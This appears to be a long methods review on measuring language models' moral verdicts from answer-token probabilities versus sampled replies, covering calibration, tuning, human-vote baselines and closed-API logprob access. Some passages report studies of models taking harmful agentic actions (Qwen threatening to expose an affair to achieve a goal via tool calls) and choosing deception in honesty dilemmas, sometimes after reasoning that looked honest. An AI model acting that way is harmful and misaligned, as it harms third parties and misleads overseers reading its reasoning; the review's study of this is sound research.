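A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 80 percent of the days given an 80 percent chance of rain. The doctor's dilemma has no outcome to check, so a researcher needs another standard. For some non-moral questions, the prompt determines the right probability.

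Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, tested 12 models on such questions. One prompt describes someone drawing a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones, and stops just before the marble's colour. Red has a chance of 50.3 percent, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7 percent. Always giving the more numerous option 70 percent came closer to the right probabilities than any of the models did. GPT-4o-mini often favoured the first option listed and Llama-3.1-8B the second, regardless of the numbers.

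In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) tested models on ten familiar chance situations, such as coin flips and dice rolls. For a fair coin flip, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek both gave "heads" a probability above 0.99. For a fair six-sided die, GPT-4.1 gave 4 a probability of 0.92 instead of 0.17. Every answer was a possible outcome, but the probabilities never matched the true chances. A valid-answer mass near one is therefore not evidence that the probabilities of the individual answers are calibrated.

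Giving one answer an extreme probability can still be a sensible way to choose. Someone who has to guess the colour of a marble does best by always guessing red, even if red is only slightly more likely. GPT-4o's 0.997 may come from this rule rather than from an error about the odds. The rule also explains how a model could assign a probability of 0.997 to warning the partner when the considerations on each side are almost balanced. It doesn't explain the coin result, where neither side is more likely, or the effects of order.

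### Sharpening by instruction tuning

Training after the base stage is a likely source of extreme probabilities. Lovering and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of eight open models. Tuning usually raised the total probability of valid answers, for example from 0.39 to 0.99 for Gemma 2 9B on the marble questions, but it concentrated that probability on fewer answers. Average entropy fell by 0.50 bits on the marble questions, 0.36 on similar word problems and 1.19 on requests for a random whole number. The tuned models were left with about half the entropy they would have had if their probabilities matched the stated chances. Only the tuned models were instructed to match the numbers in the prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. However, that instruction should have brought them closer to the right probabilities, which makes their lower entropy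 more striking.

*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) reports similar sharpening in the opening words of mathematical solutions. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma4-31B put almost all its probability on one opening token, while the base version spread it more widely. Even a very unlikely opening could still lead to a correct solution. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most likely first token had an average probability of 0.65, and the twentieth most likely had 0.000013. When forced to start with the twentieth, the model solved 85.4 percent of the problems, compared with 87.7 percent for the most likely token.

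Kim and No trace part of the sharpening to reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the final answer and rewards the whole solution. The reward makes every token in a successful solution more likely, including an opening such as "First" or "Let" that did little to solve the problem. The most common opening appears in the largest number of successful solutions, so it gains the most, and its probability rose steadily during training. These openings don't express a verdict, so the result doesn't apply directly to "A" and "B", but it shows that training can push a first-token probability toward 1 even when the alternatives are nearly as good.

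If tuning multiplied all of a model's log-odds by the same factor, the ranking of its dilemmas from closest to clearest would stay the same, but every entropy other than 1 bit would change. Doubling the log-odds in the doctor's example would raise the probability from 0.80 to 0.94 and lower the entropy from 0.722 to 0.323 bits. Comparing the entropies of different dilemmas within one model is therefore safer than comparing entropies between models.

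### Human votes as a standard

Several moral studies use the division of human votes as the standard. Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, compared next-token probabilities with votes from Scruples, a collection of everyday moral cases. For its 10,000 dilemmas, paid online workers had chosen the less ethical of two actions. One of the study's measures was cross-entropy. If h is the share of people who chose an action and q is the probability the model gave it, the score for that dilemma is

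$$-h\ln q - (1-h)\ln(1-q)$$

A lower score is better. A probability of 0.5 always scores 0.693, regardless of how the votes are split. If 70 percent of people chose an action and the model gave it a probability of 0.95, the score would be 0.935, which is worse than 0.693 even though the model gave the majority's choice the higher probability.

| Model | Before training on the votes | After |
|---|---|---|
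| Zephyr-7B | 0.732 | 0.699 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.743 | 0.684 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

By this measure, all three open models initially did worse than a constant prediction of 0.5, and only Llama did better after fine-tuning. GPT-4o scored 0.669 without fine-tuning. The prompts probably account for some of the error. They asked which action was less ethical, with "Yes" meaning the first and "No" the second, and the study doesn't mention swapping the two. In one case, 80 percent of people thought being angry at a distrustful boyfriend was less ethical than posting amateur work on a piano forum. Mistral gave the piano post, which was listed first, a 0.95 probability of being the less ethical action.

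In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used sampled answers instead of token probabilities. They collected 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They had each model judge each dilemma as many times as people had, then compared the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the human share. The average gap was 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. It was small when nearly everyone agreed and rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models when people were almost evenly divided.

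Any model with firm answers would show this pattern. If it always gave the majority verdict, the gap would be 0.05 when 95 percent of people agreed and 0.45 when 55 percent did. Chance also adds to the gap. Each dilemma had about 32 human judgments, and two samples of that size from the same even split differ by about 0.10 on average. In addition, the people judged the original posts, while the models judged rewritten versions.

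Even a perfect measurement of how people's verdicts split would not show how uncertain one model should be. Suppose 60 of 100 doctors would always warn the partner and 40 would always keep the patient's confidence. Their votes have an entropy of 0.971 bits, but all of it comes from differences between doctors, since each doctor is certain. A verdict probability from a single prompt describes one respondent. A model that assigned a probability of 0.60 to warning the partner would match the votes but be less decided than any of the doctors. At 0.99, it would be about as firm as each of them.

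Matching the votes makes more sense for a model meant to represent a population. Russo and colleagues argue that people who seek advice on an ambiguous case can benefit from a range of views. But a model that sampled its verdict at 60 to 40 would still give each user only one view. The split to match would also depend on whether the researcher surveyed Reddit users, paid online workers or doctors. Huang reports human choice rates beside the models' stances as "context, not a target".

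A researcher can test calibration on this subject by asking the model what share of doctors would warn the partner and comparing its forecast with a survey. That question has a correct answer, but the result measures how well the model predicts doctors' opinions, which can be very different from the model's own verdict.

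## Whether the probability matches what the model says and does

A corrected verdict probability of 0.667 for warning the partner describes one token in reply to one prompt. It isn't enough alone to conclude that the model would recommend a warning in about two-thirds of its written replies, or that it would send the warning about as often if it ran the clinic's messaging system. Researchers have tested whether the probability matches what models write and what they do, and the results range from almost perfect agreement to no detectable connection.

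### First tokens and written answers

The best-known objection to first-token readouts comes from two 2024 papers by largely the same team. *My Answer is C* tested six instruction-tuned models, three from the Llama 2 family and three from Mistral, on 414 survey questions about public issues. The researchers noted which option letter had the highest first-token probability, let the model write its full reply, and used a trained classifier to identify the option chosen in the reply. They did this for ten orders of the options. The most probable letter differed from the option in the reply in up to 66.2 percent of cases for Llama2-7b-Chat, but in only 13.3 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version.

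Refusals accounted for much of the difference. On MMLU, the exam used in many of the studies above, Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in the subject "moral scenarios", while its first-token probabilities still produced a letter for each one. Refusals were not the only cause. When the prompt included a sample question with "Answer: C", the first-token choice of Llama2-70b-Chat was C about 85 percent of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

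Most of these mismatches probably come from a low valid-answer mass. The researchers had the models write the most probable token at every step, so a reply began with an option letter whenever a letter was the most probable first token. A mismatch could occur only if the reply began with something else or later contradicted its first letter. In the earlier example with a valid-answer mass of 0.05, the first-token choice is A, but nearly every reply begins with something else and may give any answer.

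In the second paper, Wang and colleagues told four models to answer MMLU questions with only a single letter. The first-token answer did not match the written answer in 10.2 percent of cases for Mistral-7B, 35.3 and 51.4 percent for two Llama 2 models, and 56.8 percent for Gemma-7B. Gemma usually began by repeating the word "Answer:", and Llama 2 began with a space. Reading a later token instead helped slightly, but the written answers remained more stable. When the researchers shuffled the options, the entropy of Gemma's choices was 0.87 bits for first tokens and 0.56 for written answers. Mistral, which usually did start with a letter, had an entropy of 0.52 bits by both methods. Gemma's accuracy was 30.2 percent by first token and 50.8 percent by written answer, so the first-token reading understated what the model could do.

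For five of the six models, the written answers to the survey questions were also more consistent. Refusals may explain part of this, because a model that always refuses never changes its answer.

These rates describe models from 2023 and early 2024 and shouldn't be applied to current ones. In the two newer open-weight models that Huang checked, sampled answers closely followed the answer-token probabilities, as one would expect when the answer token is the whole answer. When a reply can open in any way, its first token still has little to do with its conclusion. In the mathematics tests by Kim and No, for example, the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B solved nearly the same share of problems whichever of its twenty most likely opening tokens it had to start with. The objection therefore still holds for free-form replies, but a researcher can largely avoid it by checking that the model answers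 with a label.

### Asking for a judgment or reading it from the text

Written answers have a weakness too, since they may not reflect a judgment that the model's probabilities contain. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested this for knowledge of language. Their direct measurement of whether a model prefers grammatical English compares the probabilities it gives to sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The alternative, a metalinguistic prompt, asks the model whether a sentence is good English or which of two sentences is better.

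Hu and Levy compared reading a model's probabilities directly with three kinds of metalinguistic prompt, which ask the model about language. They tested three Flan-T5 models and three from the GPT-3 generation on four tasks: predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible word ("The archer released the arrow" or "the interview"), judging single sentences, and comparing pairs. The direct method did best in nearly every test. Results from the prompts correlated less with the direct results as the prompt and task became less like plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about language doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. They suggest treating the model's probabilities as its competence and its replies to prompts as its performance.

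This result supports answer-token readouts less than it seems to, though researchers sometimes cite it in their favor. Hu and Levy also scored the metalinguistic prompts from token probabilities, by comparing "Yes" with "No" or "1" with "2". In their terms, asking whether the doctor should do A or B is a metalinguistic prompt, even when the answer is read from the probability of "A". The nearest moral counterpart to their direct method is to give the model an unfinished sentence such as "Warning the partner is" and compare the probabilities of evaluative words that could come next.

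It is doubtful that the advantage carries over to moral judgments, even for that format. Most published English is grammatical, so a model trained to predict text tends to give grammatical sentences a higher probability. But a moral view can be common in the training text and still be wrong. Hu and Levy's study also predates current chat models, and it gave the models no examples or room to reason, either of which might have improved their answers to questions.

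There is also evidence that models can fail in the opposite way, describing the right probabilities but not following them. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measures how far models' answers depart from a target distribution, using total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities). Instruction-tuned models were further from the target than their base versions, by an average of 0.15 in the Llama family, 0.26 in Mistral and 0.34 in Qwen. When the researchers moved the parameters of a base Qwen2.5 model step by step toward those of the tuned version, the distance rose from 0.198 to 0.459 and the probability of the most likely answer from 0.59 to 0.95.

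A model's stated probability of recommending a warning to the partner might thus be 60 percent when it actually recommends one 95 percent of the time, a distance of 0.35. Sampling the model's decisions is therefore a better check on a token probability than the stated probability, which is a poor one.

### When the answer token fixes the action

Jaipersaud and Creager tested whether an answer token predicts an action. They paired 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts, in which Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could achieve its goal only by doing the harm. In one, the model could keep a regional hospital from closing permanently only by threatening to reveal someone's affair.

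The test had two stages. The model first answered a short A/B question about the conflict. The researchers then told it to act, and it had to call one of two software tools, one of which carried out the harm while the other declined it. To see what followed each answer, they also wrote the answer token into the conversation themselves, once for the harmful option and once for refusal, whatever the model would have preferred. Let w be the probability of the harmful answer token, q<sub>1</sub> the probability of the harmful tool call after that token, and q<sub>0</sub> the probability of the harmful call after the refusal token. Then

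$$p(\text{harmful action}) = (1-w)\,q_0 + w\,q_1$$

The fitted values were 0.981 for q<sub>1</sub> and 0.034 for q<sub>0</sub>. The raw counts were similar. The model made 2,483 harmful calls after 2,520 inserted harmful tokens and 71 after 2,520 refusal tokens. Letting the two values vary with the conflict hardly improved the predictions. The formula therefore reduces to about 0.034 + 0.947w, so the answer-token probability was close to the probability of the action.

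Suppose the same values applied to the doctor's case, and the model had one tool for warning the partner and another for keeping the confidence. The study used a temperature of 0.7, which raises the verdict probability from 0.80 to 0.88. The probability of the model sending the warning would then be 0.034 + 0.947 × 0.88 = 0.87.

This result shows that the model acts consistently with an answer it has already given, not that the answer reveals a preference behind the action. In 62 of the 252 conflicts, the model almost never chose or carried out the harm when no token was inserted. The researchers inserted the harmful token 620 times in those conflicts. Across the whole experiment, only 37 inserted harmful tokens failed to produce a harmful call, so even if all 37 were in these conflicts, the model carried out the harm at least 94 percent of the time. Inserting a single letter that the model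 would hardly ever have written was enough to reverse its action. The token probability predicts the action here because it determines which letter enters the conversation.

### The same conflicts in other formats

The agreement did not hold when the conversation contained no earlier answer. Jaipersaud and Creager rewrote 94 of the conflicts as fuller fictional scenarios and asked the model for its next step in three separate formats. The model chose between two labels, described its action in a sentence, or called one of five tools. A second model classified the sentences and tool calls as harmful, refusing or neither.

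| Format | Rate of the harmful action | Share of replies that settle the conflict | Harmful share of those replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels, read from logits | 0.375 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Free text | 0.478 | 0.917 | 0.521 |
| Tool call | 0.738 | 0.869 | 0.849 |

The first column understates the gap between formats. Rescaling to two labels excludes other replies, so the fair comparison is with the last column, which also excludes them, as in the section on rescaling. The harmful share rises from 0.375 for the labels to 0.849 for tool calls, and the log-odds rise from −0.51 to 1.73. On average, the label probabilities favored refusal, but when the model chose one of the two options in the tool-call format, it chose the harmful one more than five times out of six.

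The two results are compatible because the tests measured different things. In the two-stage test, the model acted with its earlier answer visible, and the two tools matched the two options, so it only had to repeat its decision in another form. In the scenarios, it made a new decision in each format, and the alternatives differed between formats. The study doesn't establish why tool calls produced more harm. A list of tools may make acting seem expected, for example, or the labels may draw attention to the harm by stating it as one of two outcomes.

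The wording around the labels mattered as well. Jaipersaud and Creager fitted a line that put the logit difference in favour of harm in the full scenario at about −7.53 + 1.10d, where d is the difference in the short question. On this line, a conflict with a difference of 5 in the short question (a 0.993 probability of harm) would have an expected difference of −2.03 in the full scenario (a probability of 0.12). The order of the conflicts was more consistent, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The short question therefore gave a rough idea of which conflicts were most likely to end in harm, but a very poor estimate of how likely that was.

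The model took the harmful action less often when it had to find things out for itself. In a simulated mailbox, it did so in 45.3 percent of runs when the prompt stated that this was the only way to save the goal, and in 25.4 percent when it had to infer this from open messages. When it also had to find the messages, the rate fell to the 2.8 percent mentioned earlier, mainly because in most runs the model never settled the conflict. All of these figures come from one model, released in 2024, so other models may not show the same close match or the same gaps between formats.

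### Preferences that do not work as incentives

A consistent set of choices may also have no effect on how hard a model works. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models repeatedly choose between two outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of one nationality or another, or adopting one policy or another. From these choices they estimated a utility for every outcome, a score that rises with the model's tendency to choose it. The scores predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices, so the preferences were very consistent.

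They then gave each model writing tasks framed as competitions. In the prompt, they promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won. Half the texts were written for an outcome the model had ranked high, and half for one it had ranked low. Three judge models compared the texts without seeing the promise. Texts written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time (95 percent interval 48.7 to 53.6), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage.

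The models wrote better when the prompt urged them to make a strong effort. Their responses won 76.8 percent of comparisons, and the effect was clear in 25 of the 28 combinations. Tying success to a harmful cause lowered the win rate to 40.5 percent against a prompt with no cause. The judges and tasks were therefore sensitive enough to detect differences in quality.

The null result is less surprising given that, in three of the four groups of outcomes, both the preferred and the less preferred outcome saved lives. A person who would rather save one group than another might still work equally hard for either. But Zhou and Ackerman also report that models did no better when offered a preferred outcome than when offered none. A verdict probability of 0.95 for warning the partner may predict what the model recommends, but it is no evidence that the model would work harder on a task because it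 led to the warning.

### Decisions in the model's own words

Huang provides the most direct evidence that a model's short answer to a moral dilemma can agree with its free-form answer. Besides the yes/no questions and ratings described earlier, he asked models to say in their own words what they would do, with no scale, labels or printed options. The test covered 21 of his 23 configurations and produced 23,035 replies. Two judge models, one Claude and one GPT, then recorded which action each reply chose, if any.

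Both judges found a clear decision in 97.5 percent of the replies, and they agreed on 99.3 percent of those that both scored. In all 159 disagreements, one judge saw a decision and the other saw none. Reversing the order of the options shown to a judge changed none of 2,257 pairs of decisions. Huang checked 120 difficult cases without seeing the judges' labels. He agreed with them on nearly every decision, but less often on whether the model had made one.

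The 99.3 percent figure is the agreement between the two judges, so it shows only that the replies were easy to classify. To compare free text with short answers, Huang correlated the free-text stance with the graded ratings across the dilemmas for each configuration. The median correlation was 0.87, and it was also 0.87 when he used yes/no questions with balanced wording instead of ratings. A single unbalanced yes/no question might have correlated much less with the free text, because some of these models strongly favoured "no".

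A correlation measures whether two methods put the dilemmas in a similar order and spacing. It doesn't change if one method gives a stance 0.3 higher on every dilemma. Huang's result is therefore compatible with the shifts that Jaipersaud and Creager found between formats, where conflicts also kept much of their order but their average level changed.

A researcher can run the same comparison for a token readout and report both the order and the level. Suppose the doctor's prompt, without options, produces 50 written replies, of which 41 recommend a warning, 7 recommend confidentiality and 2 take no side. Among the 48 replies that take a side, the share recommending a warning is 0.85, with a standard error of 0.05. The corrected readout was 0.667. Both methods favour warning the partner, but they differ by more than three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Repeating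 this for a sample of dilemmas gives a correlation between the two methods and an average difference in log-odds. If the correlation is high but the average difference is large, the readout is better suited to ranking dilemmas than to predicting how often the model will recommend an action.

### Before and after deliberation

Deliberation can change the verdict as well as the format. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) compared an immediate reading with one taken after the model had reasoned. Their dilemmas were ones where being honest meant a personal loss. In one, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis, and that person would lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000 by correcting the mistake. The options were labelled A and B, in random order.

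The researchers measured the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly after the dilemma. They also measured them after the model had written 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of deliberation, or an unrestricted number, and then been prompted for its decision. They tested six open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families, and Gemini 3 Flash.

In the immediate readings, honesty was the more probable option about 80 percent of the time. Deliberation raised the probability of honesty more often than it lowered it. Longer deliberation generally had a larger effect, though length made little difference in Gemini. The dilemmas that changed from deception to honesty were mostly different for each model. For an average pair of models, only 17 percent of the dilemmas that changed in at least one model changed in both.

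Deliberation also weakened the models' bias toward the option listed last. It raised honesty more when the deceptive option came last, which suggests that part of the gain came from correcting for order rather than from weighing reasons. However, honesty rose in nearly all conditions with either order. The request to reason can also change the reading before the model has written any reasoning. To isolate the effect of deliberation, a researcher should take the first reading from the prompt that asks for it, just before the reasoning begins. Reasoning can also change the yes/no bias, as described earlier, so the second reading needs new estimates of the corrections.

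Yuan and colleagues argue that the content of the reasoning can't fully explain its effect. They gave Gemini 3 Flash passages of deliberation by Gemma 3 27B, cut off before the decision, and asked it to predict the outcome. Gemini was right for about 97 percent of the passages that led to an honest decision but only 53 percent of those that led to a deceptive one, which they describe as no better than chance. Yet Gemma's final probabilities were above 0.9 in both groups.

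The predictions were better than that description suggests. The sample contained equal numbers of the two outcomes, so the overall accuracy was 75 percent. When Gemini predicted deception, it was right about 95 percent of the time, because it predicted deception for 53 percent of the deceptive passages and only 3 percent of the honest ones. It therefore caught about half of the deceptive decisions in advance. The other half followed reasoning that looked as if it would end in honesty, so a researcher would have needed the final answer tokens to avoid being misled about the verdict.

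The researchers also sampled five passages of reasoning for each dilemma. Answers that were deceptive at first often became honest in the other samples, while honest answers rarely changed. Yuan and colleagues take this, along with similar results from paraphrasing and from adding noise to the network, as evidence that deception is an inherently less stable state. But a general lean toward honesty would also produce this difference. If a model gave the honest answer with probability 0.80 on every draw, 80 percent of its deceptive answers would change on the next draw, but only 20 percent of its honest ones would. Some of their other tests, such as blending the network's internal states from two passages with the same answer, support their explanation more specifically.

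### One chain of thought is one sample

When a model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering, the probabilities of its answer tokens depend on that chain. The researcher therefore has to average the probabilities over several sampled chains, as described earlier for reasoning models.

Suppose a model reasons through the doctor's case twice. The first chain of thought is mostly about the partner's health, and the verdict probability of A (warn the partner) is then 0.99. The second is mostly about the patient's trust, and the probability is 0.05. The average is (0.99 + 0.05)/2 = 0.52.

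The researcher should average the probabilities here, although averaging the log-odds was the better way to remove a label bias. The model writes one kind of chain or the other before answering, so its overall chance of choosing A is the average of its chances after each kind, weighted by how often it writes that kind. Sampling chains at the model's normal settings applies these weights automatically. Averaging the log-odds of 4.60 and −2.94 would give 0.83, or a probability of 0.70, which isn't how often the model chooses A.

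The estimate of 0.52 is unreliable because it comes from only two chains. If the model writes the two kinds of chain equally often, half of all two-chain samples will contain only one kind, and the estimate will be 0.99 or 0.05. The readings have a standard deviation of 0.47, so the standard error is 0.15 with ten chains and 0.05 with a hundred. Counting which letter the model writes after each chain has a standard deviation of 0.50, so reading the probabilities is hardly more precise when each chain leads to a firm verdict. Reaching a standard error of 0.01 would take about 2,200 chains by reading probabilities and 2,500 by counting letters.

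## Models whose weights are closed

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can compute the probability of every token after any prompt. With a closed-weight model, the provider decides which of those probabilities to return, and several recent models from OpenAI and Google return none. A researcher then has to estimate the verdict probability from repeated replies, often without knowing the sampling temperature.

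### What OpenAI returns

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires programmers to remove any request for logprobs, along with the sampling settings temperature and top_p, unless the reasoning effort is "none". OpenAI gives no reason for this limit. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so the answer-token method is unavailable for them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it. The guide implies that these three return logprobs when reasoning is off but doesn't confirm it, so a researcher should send a test request before planning a study around them.

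The test request should ask for several alternative tokens, because a service may return only the sampled token's probability. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported that GPT-5.1, a model of the previous generation, returned up to five alternatives. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from the same generation, returned only one, and requests for more ended in a server error. A user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, though not from GPT-5.4 mini. Researchers can also lose access partway through a study. The person who started the thread had been able to read logprobs from GPT-5.2 until a few days earlier.

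A service that returns only the logprob of the token it sampled is still useful, because the researcher can repeat the question until each label has appeared once. In the doctor's case, "A" would have a logprob of −0.58 and "B" a logprob of −1.97, which convert to exact probabilities of 0.56 and 0.14. A "B" takes about seven replies on average to appear, and 20 replies include at least one 95 percent of the time. The rarer spelling " B", with a leading space, would take 50 replies on average. Estimating the probability of "A" by counting letters in 20 replies, without logprobs, would leave a standard error of 0.11.

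Any logprobs from the GPT-6 family come from a model with its reasoning switched off. GPT-6.1 Terra reasons at medium effort by default, so its users may get a different verdict from the one a researcher reads from the logprobs.

### What Google returns

Google introduced logprobs for its Gemini models on 16 July 2025, on Vertex AI, its cloud service for developers. A request could return the logprob of each chosen token and of up to 20 alternatives. Google's documentation page *Content generation parameters* still explained the feature in December 2025, but Google had removed the explanation by July 2026.

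A user reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had returned logprobs until that day, when Vertex AI began to reject the requests. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt found the same for the two models in the title and asked Google whether this was a bug. Someone replied that it was "WAI" ("working as intended") and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models", but gave no reason. This exchange took place on or after 21 July 2026, the day Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash.

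J_Kvt could still read logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash, although a user in the other thread had reported that logprobs stopped working for the 2.5 models too. New research groups may have trouble checking whether they still work, because on 18 September 2026 Google limited the 2.5 models on the Gemini API, its other service for developers, to people who had actively used them before.

It is unclear whether Gemini 4 returns logprobs. The forum reply covers only the 3.X models, and Google's migration guide does not list logprobs among the settings that developers must remove for Gemini 4. According to the guide, two techniques from earlier sections won't work on Gemini 4. The model rejects the "minimal" thinking level, so researchers can't reduce its reasoning below "low". It also no longer lets them write the first words of its reply, so they can't use an opening such as "Answer:" to get the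 verdict sooner.

For Anthropic's Claude models, the moral studies described so far relied on written replies. Those studies don't establish whether Anthropic's service now offers token probabilities, so a researcher should check before choosing a method.

| Models | Answer-token probabilities | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | OpenAI's guide |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Probably, with reasoning off | Implied by the same guide |
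| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | Yes, but often with few or no alternatives | Users' tests |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, with up to 20 alternatives | Google's announcement and J_Kvt's report |
| Gemini 3 models | None | Reply to J_Kvt |
| Gemini 4 models | Unclear | No statement in Google's migration guide |

### When a label is missing from the list

A list of 20 tokens may not include both labels. Let t be the smallest probability on the list and R the total probability of all the tokens that are not on it, which is one minus the sum of the list. If "B" is missing, its probability lies in the range

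$$0 \le P(B) \le \min(t, R)$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the doctor's prompt gives "A" a probability of 0.97, the twentieth most likely token has 0.0002, and "B" is missing from the list. P(B) is then at most 0.0002, so the verdict probability of warning the partner is at least 0.97/0.9702 ≈ 0.9998, and the exact value of P(B) hardly affects it. But the log-odds of keeping the confidence are at most −8.49 and have no lower bound, because they fall without limit as P(B) approaches zero.

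This causes trouble when the researcher corrects for order by averaging log-odds. Suppose that in the swapped prompt, the verdict "warn the partner" has a probability of 0.88, or log-odds of 1.99. Averaging the two verdict probabilities gives 0.94 whatever P(B) is. Averaging the log-odds gives 5.24 if P(B) equals t, and more if P(B) is smaller. Some programs replace the missing P(B) with a tiny constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With a constant of 10<sup>−10</sup>, the average becomes 12.5, mostly because of the constant the programmer chose. Using t instead gives a lower bound, and the researcher should report it as one.

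If both labels are missing from the list, it doesn't constrain the verdict probability, since the ratio of two unknown small numbers can take any value. Both can be missing when almost every reply opens with "I" or repeats part of the question.

Missing tokens are less of a problem for rating scales, which is why the estimates that Costa and colleagues used for missing digits hardly changed the mean ratings. On a scale from 0 to 5, a digit with a probability of at most 0.0002 can shift the mean by no more than 0.001. The standard deviation is more sensitive. If a model gave 0 a probability of 0.0002 and 5 the rest, the standard deviation would be 0.07, but ignoring the missing digit would reduce it to zero. The estimates could therefore considerably change the measured robustness of a model that almost never varies its rating.

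### Estimating the probability from repeated replies

Without token probabilities, the researcher can ask the same question many times and use the share of valid replies that give each verdict. If the true verdict probability is p and there are n valid replies, the standard error of that share is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At p = 0.8 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.04, so about 95 percent of such samples give a share between 0.72 and 0.88. In the doctor's case, only about 80 of 100 replies would begin with a letter. If the researcher discards the rest, the standard error rises to 0.045.

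Correcting for order takes a second sample. The standard error of one reading in log-odds is 1/√(np(1 − p)). With 100 valid replies in each order, this is 0.25 for the original prompt, where the verdict probability for warning the partner is 0.80, and 0.20 for the swapped prompt, where that probability is 0.50. The average of the two readings has a standard error of √(0.25² + 0.20²)/2 = 0.16, which gives the corrected verdict probability of 0.667 a 95 percent interval from about 0.59 to 0.73. With logits, the researcher would get the same estimate from two forward passes and no sampling error.

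Rare verdicts may not appear in the sample. If none of 100 replies recommends silence, the researcher can conclude, with 95 percent confidence, only that the probability of that verdict is below about 3 percent. The estimated log-odds are then infinite, and the usual remedy, adding half a reply to each count, produces a number that depends on the sample size. For the same model, it gives 5.3 when all of 100 replies agree and 7.6 when all of 1,000 do. It is more honest to report a bound, as with a missing label.

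Sampling can also be slow and expensive. According to Google's migration guide, Gemini 4 no longer lets users request several replies in one request, so 100 replies take 100 requests. Gemini automatically caches repeated prompts to avoid processing them again, but only from 4,096 tokens, far more than a short dilemma needs. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list a half-price service for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon requests that can wait about a day.

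A response schema, which limits the reply to a fixed list of answers, reduces wasted replies. Google's 2025 announcement used one to allow only "Positive", "Negative" and "Neutral". On a moral question, however, a schema that permits only two letters hides refusals, as a supplied opening does. Estimating how often the model declines to choose would still require a smaller sample without the schema.

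### An early survey that used sampling

In a 2023 survey, Scherrer and colleagues introduced the action likelihood and used repeated sampling to test 28 models on moral questions. Some of the models had open weights and others had closed weights, and sampling works for both. Each scenario had a description and two actions, each labeled with the moral rules it breaks. The 680 ambiguous scenarios included questions such as whether to tell a white lie.

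The researchers used the A/B, repeat and compare forms described earlier, each with the actions in both orders. They sampled at temperature 1, drawing five replies per prompt for the clear scenarios and ten for the ambiguous ones. Each model therefore gave 30 replies per clear scenario and 60 per ambiguous one. At an action likelihood of 0.8, the standard error for one scenario is about 0.07 with 30 replies and 0.05 with 60. The sampling error of an average over all 680 ambiguous scenarios is only about 0.002. A design with few replies per scenario but many scenarios therefore estimates a model's general tendencies more precisely than its verdict on a single dilemma.

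Among the few models with clear preferences in the ambiguous scenarios, the closed-weight ones tended to agree with one another. Similar training methods could explain this, but the providers do not publish enough about their training for the survey to establish the cause.

Small samples also distort entropy. A model that is evenly split on every prompt has an entropy of 1 bit, but five replies can't divide evenly, and the entropy computed from their shares averages only 0.83 bits. With ten replies, it averages 0.92 bits. Pooling five replies from each of six prompts gives 30 replies, with an average entropy of 0.98 bits. The difference of about 0.14 bits between the pooled entropy and the five-reply entropy then looks like inconsistency between question forms, although the model treats all the forms alike. Computing entropies directly from a few replies per form therefore makes undecided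 models look firmer within each form, and less consistent across forms, than they are.

### Sampling settings that the researcher can't see

Sampled shares match the probabilities from the logits only if the provider samples replies at a temperature of 1 and excludes no tokens. Huang found a close match in two open-weight models, with fitted temperatures of 1.00 and 0.90. A temperature of 0.90 would raise the doctor's verdict probability from 0.80 to 0.82. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take nearly 1,200 replies.

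Huang could run this check because he had the logits. With a closed-weight model, the researcher often can't even choose the temperature. According to Google's release notes, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore any custom temperature or top_p. A program that requests a temperature of 0 will run without an error, so its author may wrongly believe the replies are the model's most probable ones.

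A fixed top_p could do more harm than a fixed temperature. One user in the OpenAI forum thread on GPT-5.2 reported that the GPT-5 models sample with a forced top_p of 0.98, though OpenAI has not confirmed this in the thread. With that setting, the service keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.98 and discards the rest. If "A" had a probability of 0.985 and "B" had 0.010, the service would keep only "A". A researcher would never see a "B", however many replies they collected, and would think the model was certain of its verdict.

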